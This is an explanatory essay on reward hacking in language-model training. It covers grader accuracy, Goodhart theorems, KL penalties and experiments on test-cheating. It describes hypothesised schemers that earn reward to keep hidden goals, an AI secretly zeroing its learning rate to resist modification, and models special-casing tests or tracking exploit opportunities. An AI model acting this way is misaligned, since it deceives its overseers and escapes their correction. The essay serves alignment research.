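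The fuller model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar relationship, and the essay's main hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. But the model assumes that the skill an AI gains at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help it when it does think about reward, an assumption the essay calls "probably pretty unrealistic". A commenter also wanted the model to count the extra reasoning as a disadvantage. If that reasoning works only by drawing on ordinary skill, improving the skill directly may be more effective.

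A model that is penalized for an exploit early in training may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the result of training can depend on which strategies a model happens to explore first.

### Habits, task goals and reward-seeking

The same rewarded exploits could also leave a model with a simple habit or a goal concerning the task. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to compare these outcomes. It treats a model's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the model does. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to the patterns whose actions earned reward. Predicting which patterns will last therefore involves working out what each would do in training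 and how much those actions would increase its influence.

The essay applies this to a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Three kinds of motivation can earn the most reward:

- **Fitness-seekers** aim at reward itself, or at something close to it such as keeping their influence on the model's behaviour.
- **Schemers** want something after training, such as a world full of paperclips, and collect reward so that they reach deployment with that goal intact.
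- **Kludges** are collections of narrower drives, for instance to pass tests, to please the reward model and to hard-code answers where possible.

A model whose only goal is to write working software gets slightly less reward from a flawed grader, because it misses the reward for passing erroneous tests. This makes training less likely to produce the goal the designers intended, but doesn't rule it out. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the method to updating a prior belief. Reward is the evidence, and the prior depends on pretraining, how simple a goal is and how quickly a model can act on it. Training also stops long before behaviour is optimal. Many current models probably finish training without learning exploits that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them.

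Training may also change a model's beliefs without changing its aims. If a helpful model loses reward for refusing to hard-code the answer to a faulty test, it may conclude that its developers want hard-coding. It would then exploit the tests to be helpful, and might stop if someone convinced it that the developers didn't want this.

Whether training favors a habit or a more general aim depends partly on how varied the graders are. If developers use only a few kinds of grader, one narrow habit for each may be enough to earn nearly all the reward. If they keep introducing new graders, a model often has no suitable habit but can work out what will score well, so training strengthens the general aim. However, habits are faster because they don't require reasoning about reward.

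Steven Byrnes's *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. A "behaviorist" reward depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world, as almost all current rewards do. With such a reward, a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. No grader catches everything, so "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" earns more reward than "follow the rules". Byrnes expects training to favour breaking rules when it goes undetected, and he expects the resulting attitude to spread from small violations to very serious ones.

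Byrnes doubts that fake opportunities to misbehave, followed by punishment, would prevent this. He gives the example of a man whom guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the prison empty and the front door open, the man won't wait for the police, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but didn't make him like prison.

The argument gives good reason to expect some motives that depend on whether the AI would be caught, but it is less certain that these would spread to serious violations. Byrnes relied less on a gradual progression from small faults to large ones, such as from flattery to manipulation, after Shah commented. The essay is mainly about a hypothetical AI that learns and plans as the human brain does. Byrnes extends the argument to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, which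 he did not think was true of those available in 2025.

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives an example of foresight working against reward. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, although their brains would reward them for taking it. They plan using values they have already learned, so they reject the drug before the reward system can have any effect. Similarly, an AI with good values could avoid an exploit that would be rewarded, but one with bad values could carry out a harmful plan before a low reward can correct it.

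Byrnes adds that longer training tends to fit an agent's motives more closely to the reward, including the reward's errors. Stopping early limits this, but then the motives depend more on accidents of training. A designer who sees good values early in training therefore has some reason to stop training on a flawed grader, though Byrnes considers simply stopping at a fixed point too crude a solution.

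Byrnes also pointed out, in a comment on *Physics of RL*, that planning ahead is separate from treating the grader as something to interfere with. In Byrnes's example, a health AI's reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and step count. With foresight, the AI might plan to seize control of its own reward signal, or to force the user to exercise for ever. Without foresight, it might do a little of either by accident, and training could strengthen the behaviour until it became reliable. So an agent can learn to tamper with a grader without planning to, but only through a series of small steps that each earn more reward. A planner doesn't need those steps.

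### Signs of reward-seeking in trained models

Reasoning about graders seems to increase during some training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies "metagaming", in which a model thinks about how someone might be grading or overseeing it, outside the story of the task. They report on OpenAI's research blog that this reasoning increased over parts of the training of o3 and newer models, including in games and tests of ability. However, a critical reply, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, quotes the study as saying that observed successful reward hacking remained very low.

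Written reasoning is also hard to interpret. Turner notes that a model that mentions getting a higher reward may just mean doing well, may be copying what it has read about AI, or may want the reward as a means to something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, avoid this problem by changing what a model believes about its grader and testing whether its behaviour changes to match. They train two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. The second set reverses the two preferences. They define the grader gap as the rate at which the first copy uses the style minus the rate at which the second does.

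The grader gap ranges from 100 percentage points, for a model that always follows the grader, to −100, for one that always follows the other authority. The researchers measured it in successive versions of o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small and comparatively flat.

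This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what its grader rewards. But adopting the coding style a grader rewards is very different from searching for the grader's flaws. Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking and reward hacking don't imply each other, since a model can learn to skip difficult tests by habit, and a reward-seeker can behave well. They also cite an Anthropic report on its Fable 5 model that comes closer to the search at issue here. Anthropic found that the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour.

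Researchers have reason to care about an AI's motive even when the behaviour is the same. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) argues that a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward in new situations, while an AI with a kludge of narrow drives would be unlikely to pursue a highly unfamiliar strategy. The essay concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives, which might be the main cause of those motives.

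### Where the adversarial pressure comes from

In early 2023, participants in an online discussion argued over who the adversary is when people say that AI systems must be adversarially robust. The person who began the discussion could see why a public chatbot needs protection from hostile users, but argued that an AI that wants to break its own safety properties is already unsafe, so its designers must have made a serious mistake elsewhere.

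One participant answered that the agent's planning module would be the adversary. Suppose an agent has one network that proposes actions, another that predicts their results and a third that estimates how good those results are. The agent searches many possible futures and picks the action with the best estimate. If the third network's estimate for some strange situation is far too high, the search will tend to find that situation, even though no part of the agent is hostile. Another participant said the pressure comes from "the system itself", or in some cases from the training procedure that produced it.

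A third compared the problem to a tabletop role-playing game in which the players discover that the rules let them make huge explosions from bread, garlic and a healing potion. They blow up every enemy and ruin the battles the game's designer had planned. The players are playing well by flawed rules and have nothing against the designer.

The word "adversarial" may cause some of the confusion, because it suggests an opponent who tries to make the real outcome worse while raising the score. As one commenter observed, designers often need only the weaker guarantee that strong selection for the score still improves the real outcome. This may be almost the same as requiring the grader to withstand an opponent when gaming the score and improving the real outcome compete for a limited resource. For instance, if a model has a fixed amount of time to think, any time it spends guessing the tests leaves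 less for solving the problem.

Quintin Pope agreed with the person who began the discussion that an AI needn't be robust to every possible input, since people aren't. He imagines a genie who gives you a 30,000-word book optimized to convince you that it contains the solution to alignment, and asks whether you think it really would. People manage anyway because they don't look for whatever would most mislead them. Similarly, Pope said, many prompts could make ChatGPT misbehave, but it didn't steer conversations towards them, so users who weren't trying to break it were mostly unaffected. But avoiding such a search yourself doesn't protect you from someone else's, such as the one that produced the genie's book.

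Turner makes a similar argument about AI in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*. An agent that values diamonds can predict that fooling its own judgement would lead to fewer diamonds, so it has a reason not to. Turner imagines the alignment researcher Nate Soares objecting that a smarter agent considers more options, which brings back the optimizer's curse. Turner answers that the agent would also avoid becoming "smarter" in any way that made it delude itself.

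A commenter on the essay doubted that values would stay so informal. Suppose value-child has to study remotely on a tropical island, where his grandmother keeps baking him cakes. His old habits no longer fit, but he can decide that working hard is his goal and plan for it explicitly. The commenter expected very capable AIs to turn all their values into explicit goals, and to introduce errors in doing so. Another commenter replied that whether an agent adopts such a goal and keeps to it would still depend on its old habits of thought.

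Pope's and Turner's answers work best for an agent's own judgement, which it uses to pursue what it already wants. A coding agent that wants working software has a good reason not to fool itself about whether its program works. But an agent that wants reward has no such reason to avoid exploiting the test suite, which is outside the agent.

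## How accurate a training grader has to be

People who call for accurate grading differ widely on which outputs the grader has to get right. The strictest demand is that it score every possible output correctly. Nobody could check this, because there are about $10^{198}$ possible strings of 100 printable characters alone. A far weaker demand is that it score every output produced in training correctly, which in DeepSeek's run meant 5.3 million answers. A still weaker demand is that it be right often enough early in training, while the model's values are forming, which might suffice if its later mistakes do little harm.

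Turner argues against the strictest demand for robust grading. Weaker demands are harder to dismiss, and Turner came close to accepting one.

### Grading the cases that come up

Turner had asked why a grader should need to handle awkward new cases correctly. The commenter who had raised frozen software and cubic zirconium guessed that the answer depends on how many natural concepts are close to "diamond". If there were only a few, rough rewards would be enough, because training would settle on the closest one. If there are a great many, an AI can find a natural concept that fits almost any rewards, and nothing draws it to the one people have in mind. Having many similar concepts also makes it easier for values to drift. A person's politics can change gradually with the surrounding culture, without any inner struggle, and a long series of slightly wrong rewards might change an AI's values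 in the same way.

Turner doubted that better rewards were the natural remedy, since an AI might learn the wrong values even from a robust reward function. But Turner granted, for the sake of argument, that trainers might have to reward the AI very carefully in every diamond-related situation it actually experiences, until it is clever enough to steer its own training. Turner called this need for "on-trajectory" accuracy "extremely different" from needing a guarantee for every situation that could have arisen.

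The policy-gradient formula supports Turner here, because a score affects the model only if the model has produced the scored output. But the scores also change which outputs the model produces. In the earlier problem, the model writes a working program 0.1 per cent of the time, an exploit 1 per cent of the time and a failing program otherwise, so the tests initially grade 99 per cent of programs correctly. If training then eliminates the failing programs and leaves the ratio of the other two unchanged, exploits make up 91 per cent of the programs and the same tests are right only 9 per cent of the time. On-trajectory accuracy therefore has to include accuracy on the outputs that training leads to, and checking the grader before training can badly overestimate it.

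The kind of error matters too. If a fault reverses one verdict in ten at random, working programs score 0.9 on average and failing ones 0.1, so the training signal is weaker and noisier but still favors working programs. A test suite that is wrong about only one program in a hundred can do more damage if it always passes the same kind of bad program, because training can strengthen whatever produces those programs.

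Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, suggested a standard that fits this difference in comments on a draft of Turner's essay. In the situations the AI can reach, the reward only needs to track real value closely enough that the AI can't predict where the two will diverge. Turner agreed. But the standard gets harder to meet as the model improves, because errors that look random to a weak model may follow a pattern that a stronger one can learn.

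### When raising a proxy can never do harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what a guarantee over all policies would require. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the imperfect reward that training uses. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

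$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Suppose the coding model faces a single problem and must always write the same program, which can be a working one, an exploit or a failing one. The tests give these programs 1, 1 and 0, while the designers would give them 1, 0 and 0. No switch between them raises the test score and lowers the designers' score, so the tests are unhackable. (They are still not much use, because they give the model no reason to prefer the working program to the exploit.)

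The model may also mix programs. One policy writes a working program half the time and fails otherwise, so it earns 0.5 from the tests and 0.5 from the designers. Another writes a working program 30 per cent of the time and an exploit another 30 per cent. It earns 0.6 from the tests but only 0.3 from the designers, so allowing mixtures makes the tests hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the model can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value. For the coding problem, the tests would have to match the designers' score on every possible program, apart from scale and zero point.

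The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. We can therefore picture the possible policies as points in a solid shape, and each reward as a direction in which value rises. If two rewards' directions differ even slightly, some small step from one policy to another raises value under one reward and lowers it under the other. This is still true if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, because those sets also leave room for such a step.

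A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, which makes useful unhackable proxies possible. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any of three equally important rooms. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, rewarding it for only two rooms is safe, because the unrewarded room can't be worth more than a rewarded one. Rewarding it for only one room isn't safe, because the two unrewarded rooms together are worth more than the rewarded one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the general result for finite sets with a correction that excludes cases where all the policies lie on one line. With two policies of different true value, for example, a proxy that distinguishes them either ranks them correctly or reverses them.

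A language model can change its probabilities by tiny amounts, so it is much more like the model that mixes programs than like the robot. The theorem therefore strongly supports Turner's pessimism about finding a grader that is safe under any amount of optimization. It is much less informative about a particular training run, because it makes no assumption about the path training takes through the possible policies. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, and call their definition arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even for undervaluing a very good outcome that training would never find. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also considers the definition too restrictive, because only a rescaled version of the true reward counts as unhackable.

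Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers who optimize a reward have to limit either the available policies or the optimization.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

One way to limit optimization is to stop early, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) gives a rule for when to do so. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

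They use the same geometric picture. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, raising the proxy at first also raises the true reward. Eventually training reaches the boundary of the possible policies and has to turn along it. The new direction may lower the true reward while the proxy keeps rising, and this becomes more likely with each turn. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent had to cross.

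Suppose the trainer knows that the angle is at most $\theta$. Let $\eta_i$ list how often the policy at step $i$ takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The rule is to stop at the first step where

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, G.$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour, and $G$ is the most that any change could gain per unit. If the angle might be as large as 30 degrees, training should stop when the gain per unit falls below half of $G$. Before that point, no true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy can have fallen. If the gain per unit only decreases during training, which should be roughly true of most methods, stopping there also gives the best worst-case true reward.

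The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the world, because it stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The guarantee also fails if the trainer underestimates the angle. For a coding model, a trainer would have to estimate both the angle and the frequencies in $\eta$, so the result is more useful as an explanation of why long training is dangerous than as a practical rule.

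### Whether late scores matter

*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, however, argues that if trainers aren't trying to make the AI want a high score, the loss function's output probably doesn't matter in some situations late in training, such as when the AI proposes a plan for a high-tech factory. By then, a superintelligent AI could secretly set its own learning rate to zero to avoid being changed, or set the loss itself if it wanted to change. Turner therefore suggests concentrating on early and middle training, when people can also supervise the AI more easily.

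This reasoning applies only to an AI that controls its own training. A bad score can change any other model at any stage. Continued training on a flawed grader can do harm, as reflected in DeepSeek's limit on preference-based rewards and in the cheating that Khalifa and colleagues saw emerge during reinforcement learning.

A better argument for Turner's claim doesn't require superintelligence. If early training gives a coding model a strong aversion to cheating, it will hardly ever write a deliberate exploit, so the grader's errors about exploits will hardly ever affect an update. But the model will still make honest mistakes, including some programs that pass the tests and fail on an unusual input, and late training will strengthen whatever produced them. An accurate grader early in training therefore protects better against learning to cheat than against learning to be careless.

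Relying on early scores also makes mistakes in them more serious. Turner notes that a smart AI with fixed, bad values could probably avoid any update that would change those values. If an AI can protect its values from mistaken late scores, trainers can't use late scores to correct its values either, so they have to get them right the first time.

### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

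Developers often limit optimization by penalizing the model for becoming too different from the one they started with. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, training tries to maximize

$$E_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence here is the average, over the outputs of the new model, of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$, and its unit is the nat. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another must gain nothing, so $R - \beta \ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ has to be the same for every output. This gives

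$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use this form of solution, known as exponential tilting, in their proofs.

If an exploit and a working program earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. A weaker penalty makes failing programs rarer but doesn't change the ratio of exploits to working programs. On the problem where exploits start out ten times as common as working programs, they are still ten times as common at the optimum. The penalty keeps the model's original preference between honest and dishonest solutions, which is good only if the model already favored honest ones.

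If an exploit earns more than every other output, however, a fairly small weakening of the penalty can turn it from a rare problem into the model's normal behaviour. Suppose the exploit has a starting probability of one in a million and earns $\Delta$ more than the other outputs, which all earn the same. Its probability at the optimum is 2.2 per cent when $\Delta/\beta$ is 10, about 50 per cent at 13.8, and 99.8 per cent at 20.

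Some developers instead adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target. We can work out how common an exploit could become under a fixed budget of $K$ nats per output. The cheapest way to raise its probability from $q$ to $p$ is to scale down all other outputs by the same factor, so the limit is the largest $p$ that satisfies

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le K.$$

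| Starting probability of the exploit | Limit at 0.1 nats | Limit at 1 nat | Limit at 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.5% | 4.3% | 20% |

Making an exploit a million times rarer only about halves the limit, because the KL divergence needed to make the exploit common depends on the logarithm of its starting probability. A KL budget is therefore weak protection against rare exploits. However, training reaches these limits only if it finds the exploit and uses the whole budget on it. Limited exploration provides most of the protection against an exploit as rare as one in a trillion.

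The penalty's effect also depends on which model it uses as the reference. DeepSeek replaced its reference copy every 400 steps, and each replacement lets the model diverge further from where it started. If every period allowed 1 nat of divergence, an exploit that started with a probability of one in a million could reach 9.5 per cent by the end of the first period and 68 per cent by the end of the second.

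### Errors that can be arbitrarily large

A reward from unit tests can't exceed 1, but some rewards, such as the profit from trading shares, have no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues study what a KL penalty can achieve when the grader's errors may be extremely large. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$, and light-tailed otherwise.

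"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an average reward as high as you like with a KL divergence from that model as close to zero as you like. If true value is light-tailed, a policy that close to the starting model can only be slightly better than it. The reward can then become very high with almost no gain in true value, which the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart.

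Suppose one output in $t^3$ gets a reward above $t$, for any $t$ above 1. One output in a billion gets more than 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1 per cent of the time raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from the original policy of 0.15 nats. Outputs that get more than 100,000 are originally a million times rarer, but a policy needs to produce them only once in 10,000 attempts for the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.0024 nats. The policy can therefore get the same extra reward from rarer and more extreme errors while diverging less. If the rewards followed a bell curve instead, a divergence of 0.0024 nats would allow an increase of only 0.07 standard deviations.

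Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit if true value $V$ and error $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit. Under these conditions, it is safe to optimize very hard against an imperfect grader. The conditions are demanding, but this is the clearest mathematical support here for Turner's view that a grader needn't be robust to everything.

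Independence is the least realistic of these conditions. An exploit that skips the hard part of a task gets a high score because it does poor work, so the error in its score depends directly on its value. Even a grader that is right on average at every level of quality can violate the condition. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the grader makes large errors about mediocre outputs and none about very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre outputs that the grader happens to overrate, and beyond some point selecting for higher scores stops improving quality.

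The heavy-tailed result also has limits. It shows that bad policies with high rewards and low divergence exist, but training may well find a different high-scoring policy. The two reward models tested seemed to have light tails. A bounded reward, such as a test score, rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but the exploits in the table above can occur even with a bounded reward.

### Graders that change during training

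All of these results assume a fixed grader, but developers often correct their graders. In a comment on Turner's work, Byrnes argued that its objections really apply to "simple static graders". Such a grader never learns from its mistakes, can't take into account that a plan seems sketchy, and faces a search through an enormous range of plans. A more complicated grader could compare each plan with a billion known patterns and average the results. It would probably work just as well without a few of those patterns, so the values Turner describes are not the only thing that can tolerate small faults.

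In 2023, researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety organization, gave reasons to doubt that such improvements would be enough. Many alignment plans use one AI system, which they called a helper, to train or check another. They argued that helpers are likely to remain exploitable, and that the risk is especially high when a helper supplies the reward, because training then directly encourages the main system to exploit it. They cited their own attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. With less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, they trained an opponent that beat a superhuman version of it in 97 per cent of games. A later attack won 76 per cent of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than the roughly 2,000 it needs for strongly superhuman play. This is good evidence that a very capable system can have serious flaws, but the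 attackers trained their opponent specifically to find them, which is a more direct search than most training involves.

A commenter replied that training on human feedback doesn't require a robust reward model if people keep providing feedback. When the main system starts exploiting a flaw in the reward model, people reviewing its outputs see the results and give them low ratings. Developers then retrain the reward model on those ratings, which removes the flaw. Other flaws remain, but the reward model only needs on-trajectory accuracy, meaning accuracy about outputs close to those the system currently produces. On this view, a less robust reward model just needs more human feedback.

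How well this works depends partly on how many outputs people can check. If they review 1,000 outputs between updates, they have a 63 per cent chance of seeing an exploit that makes up 0.1 per cent of outputs, and are almost certain to see one that makes up 1 per cent. They could therefore catch many exploits well before these became common. But this assumes the reviewers recognize an exploit when they see it. If it fools them too, more reviewing only gives the reward model more wrong ratings to learn from.

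One of the FAR AI researchers partly accepted the commenter's argument, but thought the amount of feedback needed could become impractical. People may need to correct only a modest number of outputs if the reward model generalizes well from each correction. Otherwise, they might have to correct most exploits one by one, and the number of corrections could grow exponentially. The researcher expected this problem to be most serious when developers train a system to do a task better than people can, since that requires much more training than bringing out an ability the system already has.

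They also disagreed about how much harm an exploit would do before anyone fixed it. The commenter expected it to make the system less useful, which would give developers strong commercial reasons to fix it. The researcher worried that rewarding bad behaviour might strengthen a part of the system that works against its designers. Later corrections might remove that part or only make it better at fooling the training process.

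The researcher suggested a way to reduce this danger. Developers would train the system on the current reward model, collect human ratings of the result, and use them to improve the reward model. They would then return the system to its earlier state and train it again, repeating the cycle until people approved of the result. The discarded versions would reveal the grader's flaws, and the final version would never have earned rewards from the flaws that people had caught. The method requires a lot of repeated training, and it can't remove an exploit that people mistake for good work.

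## Experiments that vary the grader or the context of training

Researchers can measure how much a grader's accuracy matters by training copies of one model against different graders. To test whether accurate grading is enough to prevent cheating, they can correct every label and see whether the model still learns to cheat. They can also keep a flawed grader and change only the prompt. If that prevents cheating, accurate grading is not necessary.

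### Search and training against one learned grader

The best-known early experiment set best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning against the same grader. Human ratings cost too much to collect for every answer, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, raised the proxy's score by one method or the other, and tracked the gold score, which rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed

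$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted separately for each method.

By these formulas, best-of-n sampling loses its whole gain in gold score at four times the KL divergence at which the score peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning also needed much more divergence to reach a similar gold score, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimization. The divergence of best-of-n sampling is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which grows very slowly with $n$. If the gold score peaked at 1,000 answers per question, which is 5.9 nats, the whole gain would disappear only at about 50 billion answers per question.

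The result favours Shah's side, because neither method had a model of the grader, yet both eventually made the answers worse. Turner's defenders can point to the rising part of the curve, where an imperfect grader was good enough to improve the answers.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same shape of curve in methods that train a model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. So a model can over-optimize without a separate grader to exploit.

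The effect of the grader's training data on the curve is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of data but gave no explicit law for its effect. In best-of-n experiments, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found over-optimization more apparent when the proxy had less training data and more pronounced when its labels were noisy. Sometimes the true reward fell from the start. Softer selection, which favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one, could reach the same peak and then stay almost level. Gentler optimization can therefore partly compensate for a weaker grader, provided its strength is set well.

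### Replacing an exact grader with a worse one

A more direct test starts with an exactly correct grader and then damages it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model explains decisions by citing the features behind them, and an exact grader can check the explanations. The starting model scored 0.731 on test cases kept out of training. After 150 steps of policy-gradient training with the exact grader, two runs scored 0.838 and 0.905.

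One damaged grader checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. Citing extra features can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Another grader scored only outcomes. It gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, and the true score drifted down to 0.714. Another kind of flaw did no harm.

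This is some of the clearest evidence that the grader's accuracy matters, because the starting model and the number of training steps stayed the same. It also fits Turner's point that a flaw can exist without affecting training. But a designer would have had trouble telling the harmless flaw from the others, since none of the problems showed up in the damaged graders' own scores.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme example of a misleading score. A 2-billion-parameter model answered questions about charts and earned reward only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose to 4.7 times its starting level, while its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. Each unit of reward brought 0.172 units of accuracy, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that took the answer itself into account.

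A complete record of a training run isn't enough to identify the responses that exploit the grader. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers a monitor that sees every prompt, response, score, probability and gradient from a run, but has no other information about which responses are correct. Suppose the grader passes two programs, and one of them is an exploit. The run would have gone exactly the same way if the other had been the exploit, so the record can't show which one it is. The monitor needs an outside check, such as a person who runs the programs on new inputs.

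Models do not always find a given flaw. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models consistently learned the exploit in all four flawed environments tested, with no instruction to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, and six never learned an exploit. Both results are compatible with the policy-gradient account, in which whether a model learns an exploit depends on what it samples.

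### Correct labels that still taught a model to cheat

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tested whether accurate grading is sufficient. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple coding problems together with some test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write code that treated a particular input as a special case, which counted as cheating. The experiment had three steps:

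1. The model wrote solutions under a prompt that told it to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing. It cheated 28 per cent of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem and kept only honest ones. Another model judged the solutions, and a researcher then checked many by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained the model on these examples by supervised learning, but deleted the encouragement to cheat from the prompt.

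On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more than the original. A copy trained on the model's honest solutions with the encouragement left in the prompt cheated less than before. The difference seems to come from the written reasoning. The solutions were filtered only by their programs, but training also strengthened the reasoning that led to them, which still showed the influence of the encouragement. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32 per cent included an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that one was wrong. In one, the model considered adding a condition to get around the faulty tests, then wrote the correct function.

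The effect depended on how much a model cheated before training. GPT-4o cheated more after training on the same kind of examples, written by the smaller GPT-4o-mini, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. But for every model, deleting the encouragement led to more cheating than keeping it. Because this held across different models, the researchers doubt that a hidden signal that a model can pick up from its own writing is the only cause.

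Turner, who mentored the project, had suggested before the experiment that correct outcome labels might still teach the wrong lesson. He thinks the result supports the view of reward as a chisel, because what the model learned depended on the thoughts that led to the rewarded program as well as on the program itself. A model can therefore learn the wrong lesson even when the grader judges every final output correctly.

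Defenders of accurate grading can reasonably reply that the labels were perfect only for the programs, and that nobody graded the reasoning the model also learned to write. One commenter added that training on written reasoning may not strengthen the computation that originally produced it, because gradient descent makes whatever change most easily raises the probability of the text. Training on the programs alone would help separate these explanations. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it.

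They also said that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheated at the time. They had confirmed it only on this task and a multiple-choice version of the task. But their result shows that a developer could remove every cheating program from a data set and still make a model more likely to cheat.

### Changing the prompt instead of the grader

If changing the prompt can make training on good labels produce bad behaviour, it may also keep training on a flawed score from doing so. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* (2025) proposes leaving the flawed score unchanged, having the model answer under a prompt that discourages cheating, and then training it on those answers as if the prompt had permitted cheating.

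A related method, inoculation prompting, asks for the bad behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used it in supervised training on imperfect data. To keep a model from learning to cheat on tests, they changed the training prompts to request code that works on the given tests and fails on other inputs. In four settings, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the desired skills. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, give a harmless example in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts tell the model to speak Spanish, it learns to use capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is removed.

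This may work because a training step reinforces cheating less when the prompt already makes the model likely to cheat. In the earlier toy model, an update that makes an output more likely is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the output's current probability. For a cheating example, this factor is 0.99 if the model would cheat 1 per cent of the time unprompted, but only 0.10 if the prompt makes it cheat 90 per cent of the time. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that most strongly elicited the behaviour before training also gave the best protection.

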